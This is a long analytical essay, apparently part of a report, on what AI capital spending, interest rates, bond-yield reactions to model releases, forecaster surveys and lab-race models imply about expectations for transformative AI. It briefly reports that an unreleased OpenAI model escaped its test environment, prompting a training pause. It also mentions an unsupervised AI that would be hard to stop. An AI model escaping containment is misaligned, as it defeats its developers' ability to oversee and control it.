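*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) is probably the most careful attempt to infer beliefs from spending. Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar companies invest just breaks even, and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify the increase in spending. Five large technology companies spent $155 billion on lasting assets in 2022, and they estimate that these companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027.

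In the model, the equipment a company wants rises in proportion to productivity. Suppose a company owns equipment worth $100 and spends $25 a year replacing the 25% that wears out. If productivity suddenly rises to 2.7 times its previous level, the company wants $270 of equipment. Reaching that in one year would cost $195, nearly eight times its usual spending. A much smaller jump in productivity can therefore produce a jump in investment of that size. The full calculation also gives a productivity increase of about 2.7 times, for the AI sector alone.

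That increase adds about 5 percentage points in total to US economic growth by 2030. Some economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimated in 2024 that productivity would gain about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. But 5 points is far less than the growth likely in a world where machines do nearly all the work.

Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios in which AI adds 20 or 58 percentage points. To get them, they assume a 50% chance of another equally large jump in each of two later years. They base this assumption on industry predictions, since the investment data alone support only the 5 points. Their method can't show whether companies are right, because it assumes the investment will pay for itself. They write that if the productivity gains never arrive, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

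### Losses that fall on other people

The cap on shareholders' losses can keep safety budgets low, and it can also make a dangerous project worth funding. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 10% chance of returning $2 trillion, for an expected profit of $100 billion. It might also cause a disaster that costs other people $20 trillion and leaves the investor with nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Investor's expected profit |
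|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 billion |
| 2% | $400 billion | $96 billion |
| 10% | $2 trillion | $80 billion |
| 50% | $10 trillion | $0 |

An investor who cared only about money would go ahead at any risk of disaster below 50%. Raising the risk from 2% to 10% adds $1.6 trillion of expected harm but reduces expected profit by only $16 billion. High spending is therefore equally compatible with believing that AI is very dangerous and believing that it is harmless.

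The example leaves out gains to customers, which could also be much larger than the investor's profit. It also leaves out the risk to the investor's own life, but someone who thinks the project will go ahead anyway can't avoid that risk by refusing to invest. The reward and the danger may grow together. An AI system that could run a company without supervision would be worth a lot, and would be hard to stop if it pursued the wrong goal.

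### Interest rates

Bonds are another place to look for investors' beliefs about AI. In an online essay that later became an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expected AI to transform the world soon would save less. They would have less reason to save if they expected to be rich in twenty years, and none if they expected to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

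A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth

Growth is the yearly increase in what people consume, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, no extinction risk and γ equal to 1, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%.

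Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. The formal version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), still includes both the hopeful and the catastrophic cases. A very high rate would therefore be evidence that investors think the stakes are enormous, but it would not show whether they expect wealth or extinction.

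Low interest rates complicate the argument that AI spending proves well-informed investors expect transformative AI. If markets are well informed, low rates count against that expectation, and if they aren't, the spending is weaker evidence too. Bond buyers and the backers of AI labs may be different people with different beliefs, which would explain why rates are low while AI spending is high.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between AI and interest rates, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made today's goods cheaper, an extra dollar would matter less to people in the future. But if it produced something new that everyone wanted, such as a treatment for aging, people might save more to afford it, and interest rates could fall.

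People who fear extinction also may not behave as the formula assumes. Many people plan for the futures in which they survive. Someone who borrows heavily because of a 20% chance of extinction will still have to repay the debt in the other 80% of cases.

Competition for wealth could also push interest rates up. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca models households that try to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives because it will be worth more to them afterwards. They accept lower returns from productive investment in exchange for this advantage, and interest rates in the model rise well before any breakthrough.

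The most damaging objection is that uncertainty holds interest rates down, because people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor tend to save as a precaution. Wachter and Wachter calculate rates for an economy in which AI already produces 39% of output and has a 4% chance each year of another productivity jump. With fairly ordinary caution about risk, the real rate is 4.18%, compared with 3.63% without AI, a difference of 0.55 percentage points. With much less caution, the difference is 0.9 points. Changes this small would be easy to miss among the other things that affect interest rates. Low rates are still hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of 10% growth every year, but they don't rule out an AI boom that would be huge by historical standards.

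The 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues also accounts for uncertainty and adds evidence that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real interest rates. Earlier studies, which often used shorter-term rates, found little or no such relationship.

### Bond prices when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how interest rates change around the release of new models, rather than how high rates are. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They measured yields on US government bonds, meaning the yearly return a buyer locks in, from 30 days before each release to about six weeks after.

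Long-term bond yields fell, for some bonds by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. A drop of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond with no interest payments by about 1%. The decline started before the models were released, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried them, and it lasted for weeks.

Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates in the same years. They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. If the forecast date for general AI moved earlier around a release, they counted it as good news about AI progress. Yields fell significantly only around the good-news releases. Removing any one, two or three releases did not eliminate the pattern.

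The first version of the study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024 and found an effect in the same direction. The result held with more data, which is reassuring, but 30 events is still a small sample for a market this noisy.

The simple theory predicts the opposite, because news of faster AI progress should raise yields if it makes people expect either faster growth or extinction. Taken literally, the theory implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by 0.098 percentage points. If the effects of all 30 releases were permanent and added up, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the normal US growth rate. It's hard to believe that investors became so pessimistic while they were paying record prices for technology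 shares.

Other explanations are easier to believe. AI may enrich people who already own a lot of shares, and they may put part of their gains into safe bonds, which would push yields down. Howard Kung and James Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling yields need not mean lower growth expectations. Faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Wachter and Wachter estimate that 2 extra percentage points of growth a year would cut US government debt after 30 years from about 120% of GDP to 65%, which could lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

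Who benefits may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared releases of open models, which anyone can download, with releases of closed models, which the developer keeps to itself. Yields fell around the closed releases but rose around the open ones.

These studies of government bonds are decent evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, because the bonds have no direct connection to any lab's profits. The studies don't settle whether investors expect AI to make the world richer, more unequal or more dangerous.

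### Railways, telecoms, the atomic bomb and the Moon

Writers often compare AI spending with famous past projects to show its scale, but the comparison depends heavily on the measure. The table shows spending in the most expensive year as a share of that year's US GDP.

| Project or boom | Peak year's share of GDP | Did investors profit? | Did society benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | No private investors | Still disputed |
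| Apollo program | 0.4% | No private investors | Yes, but hard to price |
| Telecoms, 1990s | 1.2% | Many lost heavily | Yes, mostly later |
| Railways, 1870s and 1880s | At least 2.2% | Some did, many lost | Yes, greatly |
| AI, 2026 | About 2.5% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The figures for the two government projects come from the Congressional Research Service (2009). *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) gives the telecoms peak. Slok is chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, which leads the lending for Anthropic's chips. For railways, 许 reports an average of 2.2% a year from 1870 to 1890, so the peak year must have been at least that high. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) gives the AI figure, which covers all investment in data centers and in computer and communications equipment, about $840 billion a year.

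Other definitions give quite different figures for AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, counting data center construction and networking equipment, but only the computer purchases above the pre-boom trend. Apricitas (2026), a newsletter on the US economy, includes all software investment and gets 3.5%. AI's share is therefore between 3.5 and 9 times Apollo's at its peak, and on the narrowest definition it only slightly exceeds that of the telecoms boom.

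The historical figures are uncertain too. Between March and September 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh lowered the estimated average for electrification from 1.1% of GDP to 0.5% and raised the estimate for telecoms from 0.8% to 1.1%. The forecast for AI from 2025 to 2032 rose from 2.8% to 3.63%, which would make the AI boom larger than any of these booms. The forecast assumes that the United States completes 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt.

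A project's budget is an unreliable measure of its stakes, because the cost of materials and labor can have little to do with the project's consequences. Relative to the economy, the Manhattan Project cost a third as much as the telecoms boom, yet it gave governments the means to destroy cities in minutes.

Railways are the best example of a boom that was good for society and bad for many of the people who paid for it. The crash of 1873 bankrupted more than 100 American railroads and began a five-year depression (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). Yet the network kept growing, from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, though railways caused only part of that increase. Wachter and Wachter note that owners eventually abandoned about 63% of the track, but mostly decades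 later, when cars and trucks had taken over much of the traffic.

Farmers and merchants gained from railways partly because the railway companies couldn't keep all the benefits. Law and regulation eventually made the companies charge by weight and distance rather than take a share of a crop's value, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. AI companies face no comparable rule today. Competition may limit what they charge, but a company that pulled far ahead of the others could charge customers much closer to what its AI was worth to them.

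AI hardware also won't last as long as railway track or fiber. Track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and fiber that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s carried internet traffic long after its first owners had gone bankrupt. A crash in AI would leave behind useful buildings and power connections, but most of the money would have gone into computer equipment that soon becomes outdated.

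### A bubble, or a product people want

Some investors may not believe in the prize. A person who thinks an AI share is worth $60 might still pay $100 for it, expecting to sell it for $120 next year. In the break-even sum, V is then the price the investor expects other buyers to pay, so the purchase is evidence of what the investor thinks about other investors.

Professional investors can have good reasons to buy stocks that look expensive. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A fund manager who avoided those seven because they looked expensive would have fallen far behind the market and probably lost clients. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks that hopes of future profits have lifted the stock market and that companies are investing heavily to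 be among the first whose AI products catch on.

Executives may also spend heavily because they like running bigger companies, which economists call empire building. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't easily stop him from spending too much. This explanation is most plausible when a company has more cash than good ways to invest it. It is weaker now that the largest builders need outside money and have to convince lenders as well.

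If there is a bubble, the stock market is more exposed than the construction business. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what the United States would look like without the AI boom. Data center spending above its earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the money went to imports. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, bring the total effect to about 0.6%.

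In the same model, an end to both booms would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next, well short of a recession. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book about the crash of 1873, is much more worried. In *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026), he points out that the railroad boom before that crash also reached 2% to 3% of GDP. A model fitted to several decades of modern data may not capture the effects of a financial panic, so Furman's result is better as an estimate of the ordinary effects of a downturn than as a limit on the possible damage.

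None of these GDP effects is evidence that AI is useful, since building anything on this scale would raise demand. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity looks small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. AI use is spreading quickly, but most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

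Revenue is the best argument against the view that AI spending is a bubble. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025 to $105 billion a year in August 2026. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Customers who pay by the month don't gain from a rising share price, so they must find the product useful or at least worth trying.

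You and Bye caution that the 2026 surge may have come from coding agents becoming good enough to use, as happened earlier with ChatGPT, and that growth could slow once most programmers have them. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive, but it shows that either growth slows fairly soon or AI changes the economy beyond recognition.

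A company could expect this investment to pay off through better versions of today's products, without believing that AI will outperform people at everything. If the United States keeps spending $840 billion a year on data centers and equipment, and customers have to cover all of it, the generative AI market would have to grow a little more than fourfold from August, when it was approaching $200 billion a year. That would take about 16 months if revenue tripled every year, or three and a half years if it grew by 50% a year. The revenue target is too low in that it leaves out electricity, salaries and profit, but too high in that it counts equipment that serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers.

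Falling rental prices for chips suggest that the rewards may be smaller than the spending implies. In early December 2026, The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips. Suppose an owner pays $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, and rents it out 80% of the time for four years. At $2 an hour, the chip earns about $56,000. At $1.40, it earns about $39,000, which is less than it cost, even before electricity.

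Rents can fall even when demand for AI doesn't, because new supply catches up with a shortage or a faster chip makes older ones less attractive. A few months earlier, Anthropic had paid well above its usual prices to get computing at short notice. If rents keep falling while labs' revenue grows, the most likely explanation is that builders added capacity faster than demand grew, which would hurt the owners of chips and help labs that rent them. A fall in both rents and revenue would be much better evidence of a bubble.

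### Asking people directly

Unlike spending, surveys can separate how likely people think an outcome is from how valuable they think it would be. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

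Anthropic surveyed its own staff and US adults in August and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

The two surveys contradict each other less than they appear to, because they asked about different milestones. An AI system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good lawyer or event planner, so Anthropic's milestone should come much earlier. Anthropic's staff also see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job there, and their shares give them a reason to hope for it. The main advantage of spending as evidence is that spenders lose money if they are wrong,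 whereas nobody on either panel had to pay for a wrong answer.

Still, the dates help narrow down what investors in chips are betting on. At a required return of 10% a year, a dollar in 2050 is worth about 10 cents in 2026, and chips bought now will be nearly worthless by the early 2030s. A buyer who agreed with the median expert could not justify them by the profits from replacing professionals in 2050. The chips have to recover their cost within a few years, so their buyers must expect either a lot of revenue from AI that falls well short of that milestone, or the milestone to arrive much sooner than the panel does.

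## Spending as evidence of a race between labs

A company may invest in AI because it expects a large reward, but it may also spend more simply because its rivals do.

### How rivals bid up spending

Economists often describe this with a contest model named after Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Losers don't get their money back. If there are n equal rivals, each does best by spending:

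spending per rival = (n − 1) × V ÷ n²

Two rivals competing for a $1,000 prize would each spend $250. If one spends $250, the other can spend the same and have a 50% chance of winning, with an expected profit of $250. Spending $300 instead would raise its chance to about 55% but lower its expected profit to $245. Spending $200 would lower its chance to 44% and its expected profit to $244.

| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
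|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| 3 | $222 | $667 | $111 |
| 5 | $160 | $800 | $40 |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | $10 |

The prize is $1,000 in every row, yet five rivals spend 60% more in total than two do. The rivals would all gain by agreeing to spend less. If two rivals agreed to spend $25 each, each would still win half the time and expect a profit of $475. But a rival that broke the agreement and spent $100 would win 80% of the time and expect a profit of $700.

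An outsider therefore can't work out the size of the prize from total spending without knowing how many rivals there are. Total spending of $800 could come from five rivals competing for a prize of $1,000, or from two competing for a prize of $1,600.

The most important assumption is that the winner takes the whole prize. The formula also holds if labs divide a market in proportion to their spending, since a guaranteed fifth of $1,000 is worth as much on average as a one-in-five chance of all of it. But if five labs shared $400 of the $1,000 equally whatever they spent, they would compete only for the other $600, and their total spending would fall from $800 to $480.

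The model also assumes that the rivals are equally good at turning money into progress, that they agree on the value of the prize, and that spending affects only who wins. A lab without rivals would therefore spend nothing in the model, but a real one would still have to pay to develop the technology. Spending also depends on how strongly money affects the outcome. If the chances depended on the square root of spending, five rivals would spend only $400.

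A lab that loses the race can sometimes recover part of its spending, because chips have other uses. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its computing to Anthropic. If every lab could recover 40 cents of each dollar this way, five rivals would buy a total of $1,333 of computing to compete for a $1,000 prize.

### Trading safety for speed

Labs in a race can give up safety as well as money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

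A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than a loss. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

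s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, or s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
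| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. A leader that is far ahead can therefore be careful without losing, but one with a close rival can't.

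Some of these effects reverse under other conditions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 10), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With two teams, low enmity (e = 0.5) and μ = 1, the risk is lower when all capabilities are public (42%) than when each team knows only its own (56%).

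The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The teams in the model don't choose a budget, so it can't explain high total spending. It does suggest that a race would show up as weak safety efforts, but a lab with no rivals could also underspend on safety if other people bore most of the harm.

### Later models

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* would often be better off if they all agreed to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for their expected payoff. With five teams, publicly known capabilities and the values in the table, each team's expected payoff is about 0.07. It would be 0.20 if all five chose complete safety.

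Other models replace the single choice with a long race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams need many rounds of development to win, and safe teams pay an extra cost and move more slowly. An accident caused by ignoring precautions mainly hurts the team responsible. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share income from the AI market in every round, in proportion to their speed. Slower teams therefore earn something during the race, which weakens the assumption that the winner takes everything.

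In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which a safe choice moved them one step forward and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. Besides their taste for risk, the players' own early choices, the opponent's moves and fear of falling behind influenced how often they chose the unsafe option. A lab's managers have much more at stake than the players did, so the experiment is only suggestive evidence of how labs behave.

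*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing a risk of catastrophe. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three labs race, and would last 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the labs race and about 4% under the common rule.

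Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest, but sets the contest's strength to match an assumption that racing labs put half their computing into research. The result therefore doesn't measure how competitive real labs are. Impatience and indifference to other labs' losses explain only about a tenth of what is needed to produce the assumed behavior, so the contest has to account for the rest. If the period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would be enough. The model also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff, so it can't show whether customer demand explains the same spending.

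In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided the total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own danger, labs may put less into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice* on the effect of information. In this model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react, while firms that slow down together need to see whether the other is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

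Sharing technology has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about building better models. No lab can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### What labs say about the competition

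Anthropic's prospectus describes a race, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that the company will lose without AI that builds better AI. Mills adds that Anthropic's success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Few companies would tell investors that their business depends on automating their own research, though any would warn them about competition.

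Anthropic is also reluctant to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but wrote that limits on the speed of progress would require coordination with other companies. Some of this would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing speed limits into law.

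OpenAI has taken a similar position. Altman told staff in September 2026 that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he publicly supported the idea a few days later and said it would have a cost. OpenAI's chief scientist had already argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

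These statements fit the contest model, in which everyone gains from a truce but nobody gains by stopping alone. But they are weak evidence, because an offer to slow down if everyone else does doesn't commit a lab to anything until the others accept. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, but Gan points out that it covers safety controls and audits and doesn't limit speed.

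A leading lab may also like speed limits because they protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed such limits. Karpf sees a race "to win market share and attract investor cash", a much more ordinary prize than control of self-improving technology.

Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic simply races. He says it has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it tries to start a "race to the top" in which others copy its safety practices. He admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race toward superintelligence too, and that a lab could still set a good example from second place.

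OpenAI slowed down before any agreement existed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. That counts against the simplest version of the race explanation, in which no lab gives up time voluntarily. But the incident gave OpenAI its own reasons to pause, including the risk of lawsuits. The pause also may not have reduced its computing bill, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers or run safety experiments.

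Companies give varied reasons for building computing capacity. In November 2025 Altman made an argument mostly about customers, saying that OpenAI had to limit the use of its products because it lacked computing capacity, and that having too little was a bigger risk than having too much. Zuckerberg was more concerned with a race when he said in September 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that it would be worse to build too slowly and be badly placed when superintelligence arrived. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also called underinvestment the greater danger in 2024, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity.

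### The timing of announcements

Labs often release models or announce computing deals within days or weeks of each other. This timing is weak evidence of a race in spending. A lab needs months to train a model and often years to build a data center, so it must have committed most of the money before it saw its rival's announcement. Labs can also act at the same time for a common reason, such as the arrival of a new generation of chips.

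The growth of Anthropic's computing deals shows how hard it is to tell rivalry from expected demand. According to Parekh, the company told investors in late 2025 that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. By September 2026, journalists had counted agreements worth up to $517 billion over a longer period, for at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and Anthropic may have been trying to keep up. But Anthropic's revenue grew about eightfold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, faster than its commitments, so expected demand alone could explain the deals.

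A lab's first response to a rival is easier to see in how it uses the staff and computing it already has. About two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic limited customers' use at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. The first case suggests that labs compete on model quality, and the second that they compete for customers who have already shown they want to buy. Neither shows that OpenAI increased its total budget.

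### A race, or customers to serve

The main alternative explanation is that labs buy computing because customers want to use their models. The two explanations overlap, since labs compete for customers too, but they lead to different predictions:

| What to observe | If labs are mainly racing | If labs are mainly serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Split of computing | R&D is large even at labs with little revenue | Inference grows with revenue and takes a rising share |
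| Falling revenue | Labs protect R&D and look for money elsewhere | Labs cut back on computing |
| A rival releases a better model | Labs still in contention speed up their research | Labs that lose customers need less computing |

The split between R&D and inference is mixed evidence of a race. OpenAI's inference spending grew much faster than its R&D spending from 2024 to 2025, as one would expect if customer demand were driving the growth. Anthropic used about 60% of its computing for R&D in 2025 and perhaps 73% in the first half of 2026, which fits a race better, although the second figure is a guess. Even a reliable figure would be inconclusive, because a lab without rivals would also do research to improve its products.

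Labs with few customers are a better test of whether spending reflects a race, because current demand for their models can't explain what they spend. Z.ai spent about $20 on R&D for every dollar it spent on inference in early 2025, and Meta invests heavily in frontier models even though it earns most of its money from advertising. These companies may be racing, or they may be making the large investment that any newcomer needs before it has something to sell.

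Anthropic's customers clearly want more computing. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from charges based on use. Its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900%, so their spending had grown roughly ninefold. Axios describes paying customers facing usage limits and outages because Anthropic's capacity couldn't keep up. Anthropic also scheduled training around its busiest hours, so the same chips can serve customers by day and train a new model at night. This makes it impossible to tell which of the two uses a computing contract was for.

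On the other hand, OpenAI plans more capacity than Anthropic has signed for, although it had less revenue. Parekh gives annual revenue rates of more than $40 billion for OpenAI in July 2026 and more than $65 billion for Anthropic by early September. If current revenue determined how much computing labs bought, Anthropic should be buying more. But OpenAI also has to provide computing for many users who don't pay, and its plans are easier to change than Anthropic's contracts.

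No major frontier lab has yet reported a large fall in revenue, so the second prediction remains untested. The nearest case is Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, when quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to less than 50% while growth in compute spending rose from about 65% to 76%. Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to rivals, including OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic therefore increased its spending faster while it was falling behind, as the race explanation predicts. This doesn't rule out the customer explanation, because revenue still grew by more than $5 billion and Anthropic may have bought expensive short-term computing to serve new demand.

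A real fall in revenue would be hard to interpret too, because Anthropic's minimum payments would keep its spending high for a while even if it wanted to cut back. New contracts, short-term purchases and agreements it can cancel, such as the one with SpaceX, would show its intentions sooner.

The third prediction is also less clear than it looks, because a racing lab doesn't always respond to a rival's spending by spending more. In Tullock's model with two competitors and a $1,000 prize, the best response to a rival who spends $100 is to spend about $216. The best response rises to $250 if the rival spends $250, but falls to about $175 if the rival spends $600, because spending more than that would add too little to the chance of winning to be worth the money. A lab that cuts its spending after a rival's breakthrough may therefore have been racing all along and decided that it was too far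 behind.

Customer demand probably explains most of the recent increase in Anthropic's total computing, since its revenue grew much faster than its compute bill over the past year. Rivalry better explains the urgency of its research. Rivalry is also a stronger explanation for spending at Meta and xAI, whose models bring in less money from customers. None of these cases shows how much the labs would have spent without rivals, so they don't settle how much of the spending rivalry explains.

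### If rivals can copy the winner

Winning the race would be worth less if rivals could easily copy the leader. Suppose the leading lab earns an extra $10 billion a month until the others catch up. If that takes two years, the prize is worth $240 billion, and five rivals in Tullock's model spend a combined $192 billion competing for it. If it takes six months, the prize falls to $60 billion and total spending to $48 billion. A race would then be a poor explanation for high spending, unless labs expected their lead to last.

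Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a poorer lab can catch up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

Inventing better methods is unlikely to close that gap. A shortage of chips can force researchers to use computing more efficiently, but testing new ideas takes a lot of it, and rich labs can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

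Copying methods can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a follower still has to work out the method and train a new model, while the leader keeps working on the next one. The leader can also copy the follower's ideas, particularly if the follower publishes them.

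Training on a stronger model's answers seems to help most. Epoch AI guesses that it can make a lab's computing several times more effective, though probably not ten times. The benefit varies by skill. A 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model, trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.8% on a set of math problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions it scored only 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

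A leading lab can also keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers, which would leave followers with less to learn from. The lab would earn less from that model, so this defense appeals more to a lab that cares about its research lead than to one that mainly wants revenue.

Imitation therefore probably shortens a leader's advantage without removing it. Labs also compete for different prizes. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may aim for cheaper models rather than the most capable ones, in which case they "might not even be 'racing' toward the same thing at all". Labs with different aims compete for only some of each other's customers, so the contest model would exaggerate how much their rivalry adds to spending.

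AI that speeds up research could make a lab's lead last longer. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the labs' gains from using their own models to be noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If a lab can use its best model to build the next one faster than rivals can copy it, a lead of a few months could keep growing, and the winner might capture most of the value. Managers who expect this have reason to spend more than managers who expect rivals to copy their models, even if both expect AI to be equally useful to customers.

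## Compute and cost as legal measures of risk

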